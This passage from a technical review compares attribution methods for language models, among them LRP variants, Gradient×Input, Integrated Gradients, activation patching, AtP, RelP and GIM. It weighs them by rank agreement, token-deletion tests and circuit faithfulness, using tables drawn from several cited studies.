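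The methods also differed in how concentrated their scores were. Concentration makes a ranking easier to read, but a concentrated ranking can still favour the wrong words. The ten highest-scoring content tokens held on average 52 per cent of the total attribution for AttnLRP, 51 per cent for CP-LRP and 44 per cent for the gradient score. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (all tokens have equal shares) to nearly 1 (one token has everything), was 0.73, 0.71 and 0.68 respectively. These gaps are modest, since the ten-token share varied between cases with a standard deviation of 16 to 19 percentage points.

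### Correlations between rankings

We can also compare methods by correlating their rankings, which requires no correct answer. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) uses Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1.

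They compared several methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on a bidirectional LSTM. They did not test LRP or plain Gradient×Input, so the nearest comparison is between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, both of which used padding tokens as the baseline input.

| Dataset and task | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| SST-2, sentiment of single sentences | 0.87 | 0.05 |
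| MNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Quora, whether two questions are duplicates | 0.29 | 0.06 |

On SST-2, two methods ranked tokens in nearly the same order on the LSTM, but their rankings on the transformer were almost unrelated. There, τ was 0.05, so they put only 52 or 53 per cent of token pairs in the same order.

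Some of the disagreement probably comes from unstable estimates, not just from differences in what the methods measure. Although Grad-SHAP is a variant of Integrated Gradients, the two correlated at only 0.39 to 0.55 on DistilBERT, compared with 0.65 to 0.97 on the LSTM.

Two methods can also have a low τ when they agree on the most important words. Suppose they put the same two tokens first and second out of twenty but order the other eighteen independently. They agree on the 37 of 190 pairs that include a top token, and on average they agree on half of the other 153 and disagree on half, which gives a τ of about 0.19. In an example from Neely and colleagues, most of the methods highlighted "technically" in the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", yet the average τ was 0.01.

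Some researchers had treated a new attribution method's correlation with an established one as evidence that the new method was good. Neely and colleagues' main conclusion is that this is unjustified, because the established methods don't agree with each other and several different rankings may be reasonable for the same prediction.

No published study appears to report a direct rank correlation between Gradient×Input and a version of LRP over the tokens of a current language model. The high correlation in the Lorenz-63 experiment applies only to a small ReLU network.

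The agreement benchmark sets a lower limit on how often two methods' top two tokens differ. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP ranked the subject among its top two tokens in 88.4 per cent of the sentences, and Gradient×Input did so in 36.5 per cent. Their top two tokens therefore differed in at least 51.9 per cent of the sentences, because AttnLRP included the subject and Gradient×Input did not. By the same calculation, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit differed in at least 19 per cent, although both are decomposition methods.

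Two methods can have the same hit rate and still rank tokens differently. AttnLRP and the gradient norm each missed the subject in 22.5 per cent of the BERT-base sentences. If they never missed it in the same sentence, their top two tokens would differ in at least 45 per cent of the sentences.

The closest recent correlation study, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), ranks parts of the model instead of tokens. It compares its own method, which learns a ranking by training, with several others on models including GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. AttnLRP's rankings were similar to the learned ones. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed from the learned ones for MLP blocks but not for attention heads. Whether token rankings differ for the same reason is an open question.

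### Preferences for positions and words

Some of the disagreement between methods may come from systematic preferences for certain positions or words. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such preferences by training BERT and ModernBERT to predict random labels from random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas. They trained each model ten times and recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first. Since no position carries information about the label, they expected an unbiased method to rank each of the 20 positions first about equally often.

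They measured the departure from equal frequencies on a scale from 0 to 1. For sequences of full stops and commas, the results were:

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On ModernBERT, it selected the first token especially often. Integrated Gradients selected tokens more evenly across positions but favored full stops over commas. ModernBERT generally showed weaker position preferences than BERT and stronger preferences for particular tokens.

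A preference for the first position could be accurate, because a model trained on random labels may be more sensitive there. But the methods were applied to the same trained models, so differences between the methods can't come from the model alone. Kamp and colleagues found that, in all six combinations, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias. They cautiously suggest that an outlier is more likely to be unreliable. This inference is weak for the plain gradient, which measures something different and could disagree with the other methods without being wrong.

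The preferences were generally smaller when the models had something to learn. In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained the models to recognise causal statements, such as sentences with "because", in real text. Each input had three sentences, and the dataset contained all six possible orders. Both models solved the task almost perfectly. The plain gradient had shown a strong preference on random sequences, but it was not the most biased method on inputs with causal statements. That was Integrated Gradients on BERT and a version of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, on ModernBERT. The SHAP method had a bias of 0.11, compared with 0.01 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for altered versions of the input. The study did not include LRP or ALTI-Logit, so it can't show whether decomposition methods have similar preferences.

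## Which ranking predicts the effect of removing tokens

Researchers can test a ranking on any prompt, even one without a labelled subject, by removing a token and running the model again. If "report" ranks first for the choice between "has" and "have", removing it should change the gap between the two logits more than removing any other token. However, the result depends on how many tokens researchers remove at once, in what order, and what replaces them.

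### One at a time or one after another

Leave-one-out (LOO) removes a single token, records the change in the target, and restores the token before removing the next one:

$$\text{LOO}_i = y(x) - y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. A positive value means the token supported the target. LOO needs a forward pass for every token, so it is much slower than LRP or Gradient×Input on long texts. Researchers therefore use LOO as a reference and measure how well the faster scores correlate with it.

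A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, without restoring them, and records the target after each removal. If the ranking is good, the target falls quickly. Some tests also remove tokens in the reverse order, starting with the lowest-ranked, and the target should then stay high for as long as possible.

LOO and deletion can favour different rankings when two tokens are redundant, like "Many" and "people" in "Many people have". Suppose an attention head splits its attention evenly between two such tokens, A and B, and adds 3 to the target. The head still adds 3 if one of them is removed, because the other then gets all the attention, but it adds nothing if both are removed. A third token, C, separately adds 1, so the target is 4.

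Leave-one-out (LOO) gives A and B a score of 0 each and C a score of 1. A decomposition that holds the attention weights constant gives A and B 1.5 each and C 1. The table shows how the target changes as a deletion test removes tokens, starting with the highest-ranked.

| Order of removal | After one token | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B (LOO) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 |
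| A, B, C (decomposition) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 |

The LOO ranking is better at the first step, but the decomposition ranking is better at the second step and on average. It also does better on average if we remove the lowest-ranked tokens first. The LOO ranking then starts with A and B, which leaves 4, 1 and 0, while the decomposition ranking starts with C and leaves 3, 3 and 0. A method can therefore disagree with LOO and still beat it in a deletion test.

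The deletion curve also depends only on the order of the scores, while the correlation with LOO can depend on their sizes. For example, scores of (10, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) produce the same deletion curve, but their correlations with LOO can differ.

### Early results for text

Ali and colleagues compared Gradient×Input with CP-LRP on seven text classification datasets. Their activation test starts with a sentence made entirely of "unknown word" tokens and restores the original words, most relevant first. The probability of the correct class should rise quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Their pruning test replaces words with the same placeholder, starting with those whose relevance scores are closest to zero, and measures the squared change in the logits, which should stay small.

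| Dataset | Activation: Gradient×Input | Activation: CP-LRP | Pruning: Gradient×Input | Pruning: CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 0.920 | 0.939 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 0.847 | 0.908 | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.750 | 2.09 | 1.47 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.838 | 6.69 | 4.88 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.713 | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| MELD, sentiment in dialogue | 0.591 | 0.635 | 1.57 | 1.48 |
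| SEMAINE, emotion in dialogue | 0.529 | 0.606 | 1.43 | 1.08 |

CP-LRP did better in all fourteen comparisons. Gradient×Input was still much better than a random order, which scored 0.664 and 3.97 on SST-2. Neither test removes the most relevant words first. The pruning test also ignores the sign of the scores, so it can't detect a method that gives words the wrong sign.

Most of the improvement came from freezing the LayerNorm divisor. On SST-2, this change alone raised the activation score to 0.907, close to the full method's 0.908. Freezing only the attention weights gave 0.855, and on IMDB it did slightly worse than plain Gradient×Input (0.911 against 0.920).

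The original 2024 AttnLRP experiments included larger language models. Tokens were removed once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and the score was the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area indicates a better ranking, and a random ranking gives an area of about zero.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
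|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.77 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 1.74 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 1.76 |

On Llama 2, Gradient×Input was barely better than chance. AttnLRP clearly beat CP-LRP on both Llama tasks, but the difference between them on Flan-T5-XL was well within the reported uncertainty. On Wikipedia, CP-LRP did worse than a hybrid method that weights attention by gradients, which scored 9.79.

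The newly proposed method came first in both sets of experiments. That doesn't invalidate the results, but it makes later tests by other groups more informative.

### Leave-one-out and deletion on BERT

You et al. measured both deletion and correlation with leave-one-out (LOO) on BERT-base models that classify film reviews. They removed a token by excluding it from attention and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They used single sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDB.

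| Method | SST: correlation with LOO | SST: most relevant first | SST: least relevant first | IMDB: correlation with LOO | IMDB: most relevant first | IMDB: least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 1.00 | −0.94 | 2.20 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.26 | −3.02 | 3.73 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.25 | −2.64 | 3.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 2.70 | 1.98 |

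A lower score is better when the most relevant tokens are removed first, and a higher score is better when the least relevant are removed first. On SST, CP-LRP agreed with LOO much more closely than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP scored better when the most relevant tokens were removed first. Both scored better than LOO itself on this test, as the decomposition ranking did in the example with redundant tokens.

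On IMDB, by contrast, the two LRP methods correlated almost equally with LOO, and CP-LRP had the better deletion score. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more tokens with correlated effects, which could explain why CP-LRP gained so little there. Redundancy could also explain why LOO did so much worse on deletion, since a long review often repeats its verdict. Another possible reason is that the deletion test on IMDB removed blocks of 16 tokens, while LOO scored single tokens.

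The correlations may also understate how well some methods match LOO. You et al. again divided each set of scores by its sum, so a negative sum reverses the signs. CP-LRP scores add up to roughly the predicted logit, which is usually positive, but AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't conserve the total. If AttnLRP's sums were negative more often, the reversed signs would move its average correlation toward zero.

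You et al. tested which layers caused the difference on SST by starting with AttnLRP and freezing the attention weights in some layers, as CP-LRP does in all of them. Freezing the last six of the twelve layers raised the correlation with LOO from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for CP-LRP. Freezing the first six raised it only to 0.29. Freezing layer 10 alone raised it to 0.32, the largest effect of any single layer.

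You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's linear approximation of the softmax, which can miss the large effect of removing a token. They found that attention was spread more evenly in several middle and late layers, where they expect this error to matter.

Their deletion results complicate this explanation because the most harmful layers depend on both the dataset and the test. On SST, freezing the last six layers improved the correlation but worsened the score for removing the most relevant tokens first, from 0.05 to 0.20. On IMDB, freezing the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 but improved the deletion score from −2.64 to −2.95. The highest correlation on IMDB, 0.30, came from freezing the first seven to nine layers.

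Freezing a layer in the experiment also changed two things at once: relevance skipped the softmax, and the value received all of the product's relevance instead of half. A version that gives the value half and discards the other half would separate these effects.

Integrated Gradients was the only gradient method You et al. tested, so their results don't show whether LRP matches LOO better than plain Gradient×Input or the gradient norm does.

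### Sixty failures of language models

Tan and colleagues tested rankings of prompt tokens on mistakes that Qwen3 models made in instruction-following, coding, mathematics and agent benchmarks. For each of 60 randomly selected failures, they masked the highest-ranked tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

| Result | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tokens masked | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
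| Cases in which the prediction changed | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

Both LRP methods needed about half as many tokens as the gradient score, which failed in two of the 60 cases. Tan and colleagues call the difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP marginal.

The gradient score was probably a gradient norm. Tan and colleagues give no formula, but they cite the same work that they list under gradient norms in their review of earlier methods. A norm has no sign, so it can rank a token highly even if the token opposes the wrong answer, and masking such a token makes the mistake more likely. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from the missing sign rather than the use of gradients, so the result can't be assumed to apply to Gradient×Input.

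The test also counts any change of prediction as a success, even if the new token is wrong too. Masking a word could change the prediction just by disrupting the input, and the results don't include a comparison with randomly chosen tokens to show how often that happens. The average also combines prompts of very different lengths. Instruction prompts averaged 54 tokens and agent prompts averaged 12,374, so masking two tokens removes a much larger share of an instruction prompt.

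Tan and colleagues kept only failures in which the wrong token led by more than 1 logit and replacing that one token put the model back on the correct path. Depending on the benchmark, 17 to 41 per cent of failures met both conditions. The method may work less well for mistakes that build up over many steps.

Masking could also help with the travel itinerary example, in which the model wrote a forbidden comma and only the LRP methods emphasised the word "commas". In a separate comparison of model sizes, AttnLRP gave "commas" a clearly negative score in Qwen3-4B, meaning the word counted against writing a comma, but not in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which made the mistake.

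If mentioning commas makes the smaller model more likely to write one, masking the word should make a comma less likely, but if the word has little effect, masking it should change nothing. Tan and colleagues report only averages for the masking test, so we don't know which happens in this case.

### Newer tests on decoder-only models

Both decomposition methods in the 60-failure study were versions of LRP. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing token embeddings with zeros and measuring the probability of the correct next token. The comparison shows that a method's family doesn't determine how well it predicts the effect of removing tokens.

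With a good ranking, the probability should be low when the disruption test removes the highest-ranked tokens and high when the recovery test keeps only those tokens. The table gives the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve, so higher scores are better.

| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
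| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient×Input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), the method Jantsch and colleagues propose, had the best total on all three datasets. It sends the unembedding vector of the target word backward through a partly frozen model. At each attention head, it divides the contribution among the value, key and query paths with weights that add up to 1. Its treatment of the softmax comes from AttnLRP, which corresponds closely to weights of 1/2 for the value and 1/4 each for the key and query. LTP's success therefore indirectly supports this kind of decomposition, but Jantsch and colleagues did not compare it with any version of LRP on this task.

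DePass is also a decomposition method, but it carries the separate parts forward through the model. It was slightly better than Integrated Gradients on factual statements, slightly worse on questions, and far worse than a random order on film reviews. The poor result on film reviews came mainly from the recovery test, where keeping DePass's highest-ranked tokens scored 69.65 and keeping random tokens scored 85.93.

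The gradient scores also differed widely from one another. Gradient×Input was much better than the plain gradient on questions but slightly worse on factual statements, where it was close to random. Reporting a single result for "gradients" hides these differences.

Average attention weights did better than both Integrated Gradients and DePass on every dataset. For text classifiers, however, Ali and colleagues had found that gradient methods beat attention weights. On SST-2, Gradient×Input scored 0.847 in the activation test and last-layer attention scored 0.712. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of removal, so the reason for this reversal is unclear.

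### What a missing token does to the input

During training, language models rarely see text with arbitrary words missing. If the output changes after a token is removed, the model may be reacting to the unusual input rather than to the loss of that token's information. You et al. list this among the limitations of their leave-one-out (LOO) reference. The problem is likely to grow during a deletion test, since each step removes more tokens.

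A token's LOO score also depends on how we remove the token. Suppose tokens A and B each have a matching score of 2 and a value of 3, so a head that attends only to them outputs 3. If we exclude A from attention, B gets all the weight and the output is still 3. If we instead set A's embedding to zero, and the head has no biases, A's matching score and value both become 0. But the softmax still gives A a weight of about 0.12, so the output falls to 2.64. A's LOO score is therefore 0 when we exclude it from attention and 0.36 when we zero its embedding. Replacing A with an "unknown word" token would give a third result, because that token has its own key and value.

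Limiting which tokens the test can remove can reduce the damage. On the question and film-review datasets, Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only from the passage or review, which kept the unfinished sentence just before the predicted word intact. Comparing both orders of removal also helps, since each method is then tested on damaged text in both curves. However, the amount of damage may still differ between methods, because one ranking may lead to the removal of whole phrases and another to the removal of scattered words.

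Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, build on a softer kind of removal. It doesn't remove a fixed number of top tokens. Each token has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the test keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. A second version removes the token with probability $s_i$. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ and $D_{\text{remove}}$ be the resulting distances between the new and the original next-word probabilities, and $D_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. The two measures are

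$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

High sufficiency means that the important tokens are enough to preserve the prediction. High comprehensiveness means that removing them changes it a lot.

Huang and Chan point out that these measures favour methods with particular average scores. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.9 and 0.3, while another gives them 0.81 and 0.09. Both methods rank the tokens the same way, but the first keeps 60 per cent of the tokens on average and the second keeps 45 per cent. The first could get a better sufficiency score just because more of the text remains.

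The researchers raise each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a common target $\pi$. For a target of 0.6, the second method needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which turns its scores of 0.81 and 0.09 into 0.9 and 0.3. These are the same as the first method's scores, so the apparent difference disappears. The researchers repeat the test for different values of $\pi$ and compare the whole curves.

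This makes the comparison fairer, but it only partly answers the original objection. Every sampled text still contains some embeddings set to zero, so it can be unlike anything in the training data. Another approach fills the gap with a plausible word. Huang and Chan describe an attribution method, ReAGent, that uses a second language model to suggest replacements. The altered text is more natural, but the result depends on which words the second model suggests. Activation patching, which swaps internal activations between two inputs, can avoid gaps by using two ordinary sentences.

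Huang and Chan also test each ranking with dynamic routing, where the model recalculates its attention weights after tokens are removed, and with fixed routing, where it keeps the weights from the original text. In the example with redundant tokens, removing A under fixed routing leaves B with only half of the attention, so the head's output drops from 3 to 1.5. The LOO scores of A, B and C are then 1.5, 1.5 and 1, the same as in the decomposition that holds the weights constant.

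Fixed routing is therefore suited to measuring how much a token's value contributes while attention stays the same. Dynamic routing is the better test of what would happen if a user deleted the word, because the deployed model recalculates its attention. Using fixed routing to compare CP-LRP with Gradient×Input would favour CP-LRP, because CP-LRP also treats attention as fixed.

On Llama and Mistral models, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. So the tokens whose removal most changes a prediction are not always the smallest set that can preserve it.

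### Findings that hold across tests

LRP's advantage over simple gradient scores is the most consistent result. CP-LRP beat Gradient×Input in tests that restored relevant words and in tests that removed irrelevant ones. Both LRP methods also beat Gradient×Input in the combined test on Llama 2 and Flan-T5, and they beat what was probably the gradient norm on the Qwen3 failures. These experiments came from three research groups and covered classifiers, text generators and several ways of removing tokens. However, they all have the problem of unusual inputs, and the Qwen3 experiment used a different gradient score from the others.

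The order of CP-LRP and AttnLRP is less consistent. AttnLRP was better on Llama 2 and slightly better on the Qwen3 failures. On BERT, the better method depended on the dataset and on whether the test removed one token or many. The order also changed between GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B in the agreement benchmark.

The evidence also doesn't show that decomposition generally predicts the effect of removing tokens better than gradients do. Integrated Gradients did much worse than LRP on BERT and Llama 2, but it beat DePass on two of three datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. The rules a decomposition uses can matter more for this prediction than the fact that its scores divide up the output.

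## The same comparison for components inside the model

Activation patching uses two ordinary sentences of equal length, such as "The report about the Impressionists" and "The reports about the Impressionists", instead of removing tokens. A researcher runs the model on the second sentence and saves the activations, then runs the model on the first sentence but swaps in one saved activation, such as the output of the MLP in layer 5 at the last position. Later layers recompute their outputs as usual. If the gap between the logits of "has" and "have" falls from 3 to 1, the patch has an effect of −2.

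Each patch needs its own forward pass, so testing every component takes a lot of compute. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, using either the ordinary gradient or the gradient of a partly frozen model. They then patch a smaller set of components to see which estimate is closer to the measured effects.

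### One formula, two gradients

Let $x$ be the original sentence, $x'$ the second sentence, and $n(x)$ the activation of component $n$. The true effect of the patch is

$$c(n) = y\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - y(x)$$

Attribution patching (AtP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates this effect by a first-order Taylor approximation. Relevance patching (RelP), introduced by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keeps the formula but takes the gradient through the partly frozen model $F$:

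$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial n}, \qquad \hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial n}$$

AtP and RelP each need two forward passes and one backward pass to score all components together. If $n(x')$ were zero, AtP would be minus the component's Gradient×Input score and RelP would be minus its relevance. So the component's activation on the second sentence, $n(x')$, replaces the zero baseline.

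Suppose a model with RMSNorm has a gap of 3 for the first sentence and −3 for the second, and its two final residual stream vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Patching the whole vector changes the gap by −6. RelP also predicts −6, because the vectors have equal length and the frozen divisor is therefore correct for both. AtP predicts −4.5. Lengthening the original vector doesn't change the gap, so the ordinary gradient is zero in that direction and AtP leaves out the part of the change that lies along it. RelP would also be wrong if the patch changed the vector's length.

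### Indirect objects in eight models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on indirect object identification. In "After Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the correct next word is "Anna". The second prompt only swaps the two names, which makes "Tom" correct. The target is the difference between the logits of the two names.

They used 100 such pairs and eight models, and correlated each estimate with the effects of real patches. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the estimates are perfectly proportional to the true effects, apart from a constant. These are the results for five of the models:

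| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | MLP outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | Attention outputs: RelP | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
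| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, AtP was uncorrelated with the true effects, while RelP was strongly correlated with them. This is the most extreme case, but RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and component type, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. For attention outputs, the two methods' correlations were within 0.04 of each other in six of the eight models, mostly because AtP already did well there.

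A few components may account for much of AtP's failure on MLPs, because large values dominate a Pearson correlation. Nanda had already found the linear estimate unreliable for the first MLP of GPT-2 Small, which works like an extension of the embedding table. AtP's estimates are also poor at the first MLP in Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' heatmaps for GPT-2 Large.

RelP still did better than AtP on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, but its correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. The results from the small models may therefore not generalise to larger ones.

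The experiment also doesn't test any complete LRP method. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the normalisation divisors and activation ratios and, in the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, applied the half rule to the gates, but they kept the ordinary gradient throughout attention. The improvement therefore can't come from freezing attention weights, and it occurred even though these rules don't guarantee conservation. This supports the view that the frozen gradient is a better approximation over a large step.

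### Integrated Gradients as the competitor

Integrated Gradients is a stronger competitor to RelP than the gradient at a single point. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two methods by using them to find a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour. The components here were neurons or "features" that a separately trained network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations.

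To test a circuit $C$, the researchers replace every activation outside it with its average over many sentences and measure

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{y(C) - y(\varnothing)}{y(M) - y(\varnothing)}$$

Here $y(M)$ is the target in the intact model and $y(\varnothing)$ is its value when every activation is replaced by its average. If $y(M)$ is 3, $y(\varnothing)$ is 0.5, and the circuit alone gives 2.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, so a value near zero is best.

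When circuits were found using 300 sentences and tested on 100 others, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from IG. RelP's circuits were somewhat more faithful for neurons, and for features when the test left out the autoencoders' errors in attention and MLP layers. RelP's clearer advantage was that it needed less computation, because IG used ten integration steps.

### Saturated attention weights

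Attention causes errors that freezing the normalisation doesn't remove. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with attention scores of 10 and 0, so the first has a weight of 0.99995. If a patch replaces the first token's key and lowers its score to 0, the weight falls to 0.5. The softmax is almost flat at the original score, so AtP predicts a drop of only 0.00045, about a thousand times too small. Freezing the attention weights wouldn't help, because the estimate for the key would then be zero.

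Kramár and colleagues corrected this in 2024 with a method called AtP\*. It recomputes the attention weights for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only from there on:

$$\hat c(n) = (a_{\text{patch}} - a)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

Suppose the attention weights on two tokens change by −0.5 and +0.5. If the first token's value adds 3 to the target at full weight and the second token's value adds nothing, the estimate is −0.5 × 3 = −1.5, which is correct. Applying the correction to all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

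AtP\* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a component raises the target by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by a quarter, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0, and an important component looks irrelevant. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the −5 gives an estimate of 5, so the average is no longer zero. The drawbacks are the extra backward passes and a score that doesn't show whether the component raises or lowers the target.

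Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including a real patch to check each candidate. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. AtP beat other shortcuts, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* improved on it further. For attention components in the largest model, on a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, most of AtP\*'s improvement over AtP came from recomputing the softmax. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation depends on the pair. Real patches take a lot of compute, so the study covered few kinds of prompts and used only a single pair for some of them.

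### Positions that replace one another

A second problem with attention arises when several positions carry the same information. Take three tokens with matching scores of 4, 4 and 0, where each of the first two adds 3 to the target at full weight and the third adds nothing. The target is 2.97. Lowering the first score to 0 only reduces the target to 2.95, because most of the attention shifts to the second token. Lowering both scores to 0 reduces it to 2.

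*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* calls this attention self-repair and proves that the gradient nearly vanishes in such cases. Let $s_j$ be the matching scores, $a_j$ the weights, and $g_j = \partial y/\partial a_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

For the first token, the second token's term is zero because the two tokens have equal $g$ values. The third token's term is small because its weight is only 0.009.

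Under self-repair, the gradient correctly predicts that a single patch has little effect but misses the effect of changing both scores, whereas with a saturated softmax it mispredicts the effect of a single patch. A method that corrects for self-repair therefore does not estimate the effect of activation patching one component at a time.

In the backward pass, the paper's correction recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature by dividing the matching scores by 2 before taking the derivative. This raises the third token's weight from 0.009 to 0.063, so its difference from the first two has more effect on the gradient, which is no longer close to zero. The full method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also freezes normalisation divisors and halves the gradient at products. It uses some of LRP's rules but keeps the ordinary slope of activation functions, so it doesn't divide the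 whole target among the inputs.

Self-repair occurred in every input tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest matching scores together had a larger effect than the two separate removals combined, and the modified gradient predicted the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. But a patch early in the model may affect only some of the interacting scores, while GIM assumes it affects all of them, an assumption the paper calls naive.

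The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests such methods by building circuits of increasing size. On one of its measures, the area under the faithfulness curve, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for a version of IG and 0.93 for AtP applied to connections between components. A circuit that always matched the full model would score about 1. Scores above that come from circuits that leave out components opposing the answer, and so produce it more strongly than the model does. On the benchmark's other measure, the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, GIM was about as good as IG. GIM may be better at distinguishing supporting components from opposing ones, but its circuits don't reproduce the model more closely than IG's.

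### RelP in the circuit studies of 2026

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They also froze the attention weights, which the original study did not do. On four types of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP beat IG in nearly all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

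For larger components, RelP was still ahead of IG on average but only tied with AtP. Arora and colleagues measured the average distance from perfect faithfulness for Llama 3.1 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. RelP and AtP both scored 0.08, and two methods based on IG scored 0.10 and 0.16. RelP was better on arithmetic and the harder science questions, while AtP was better on the easier science questions and a multiple-choice task. The RelP figures are for its best-performing variant, so the tie is less favourable to RelP than it looks.

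*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Across six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters, it compared RelP with EAP-IG, a version of AtP that averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs. The two methods' component scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

For each task, they then collected the units that ranked in the top tenth for at least half the examples. The overlap between two circuits is the number of units they share divided by the number of units in either circuit. RelP's and EAP-IG's circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

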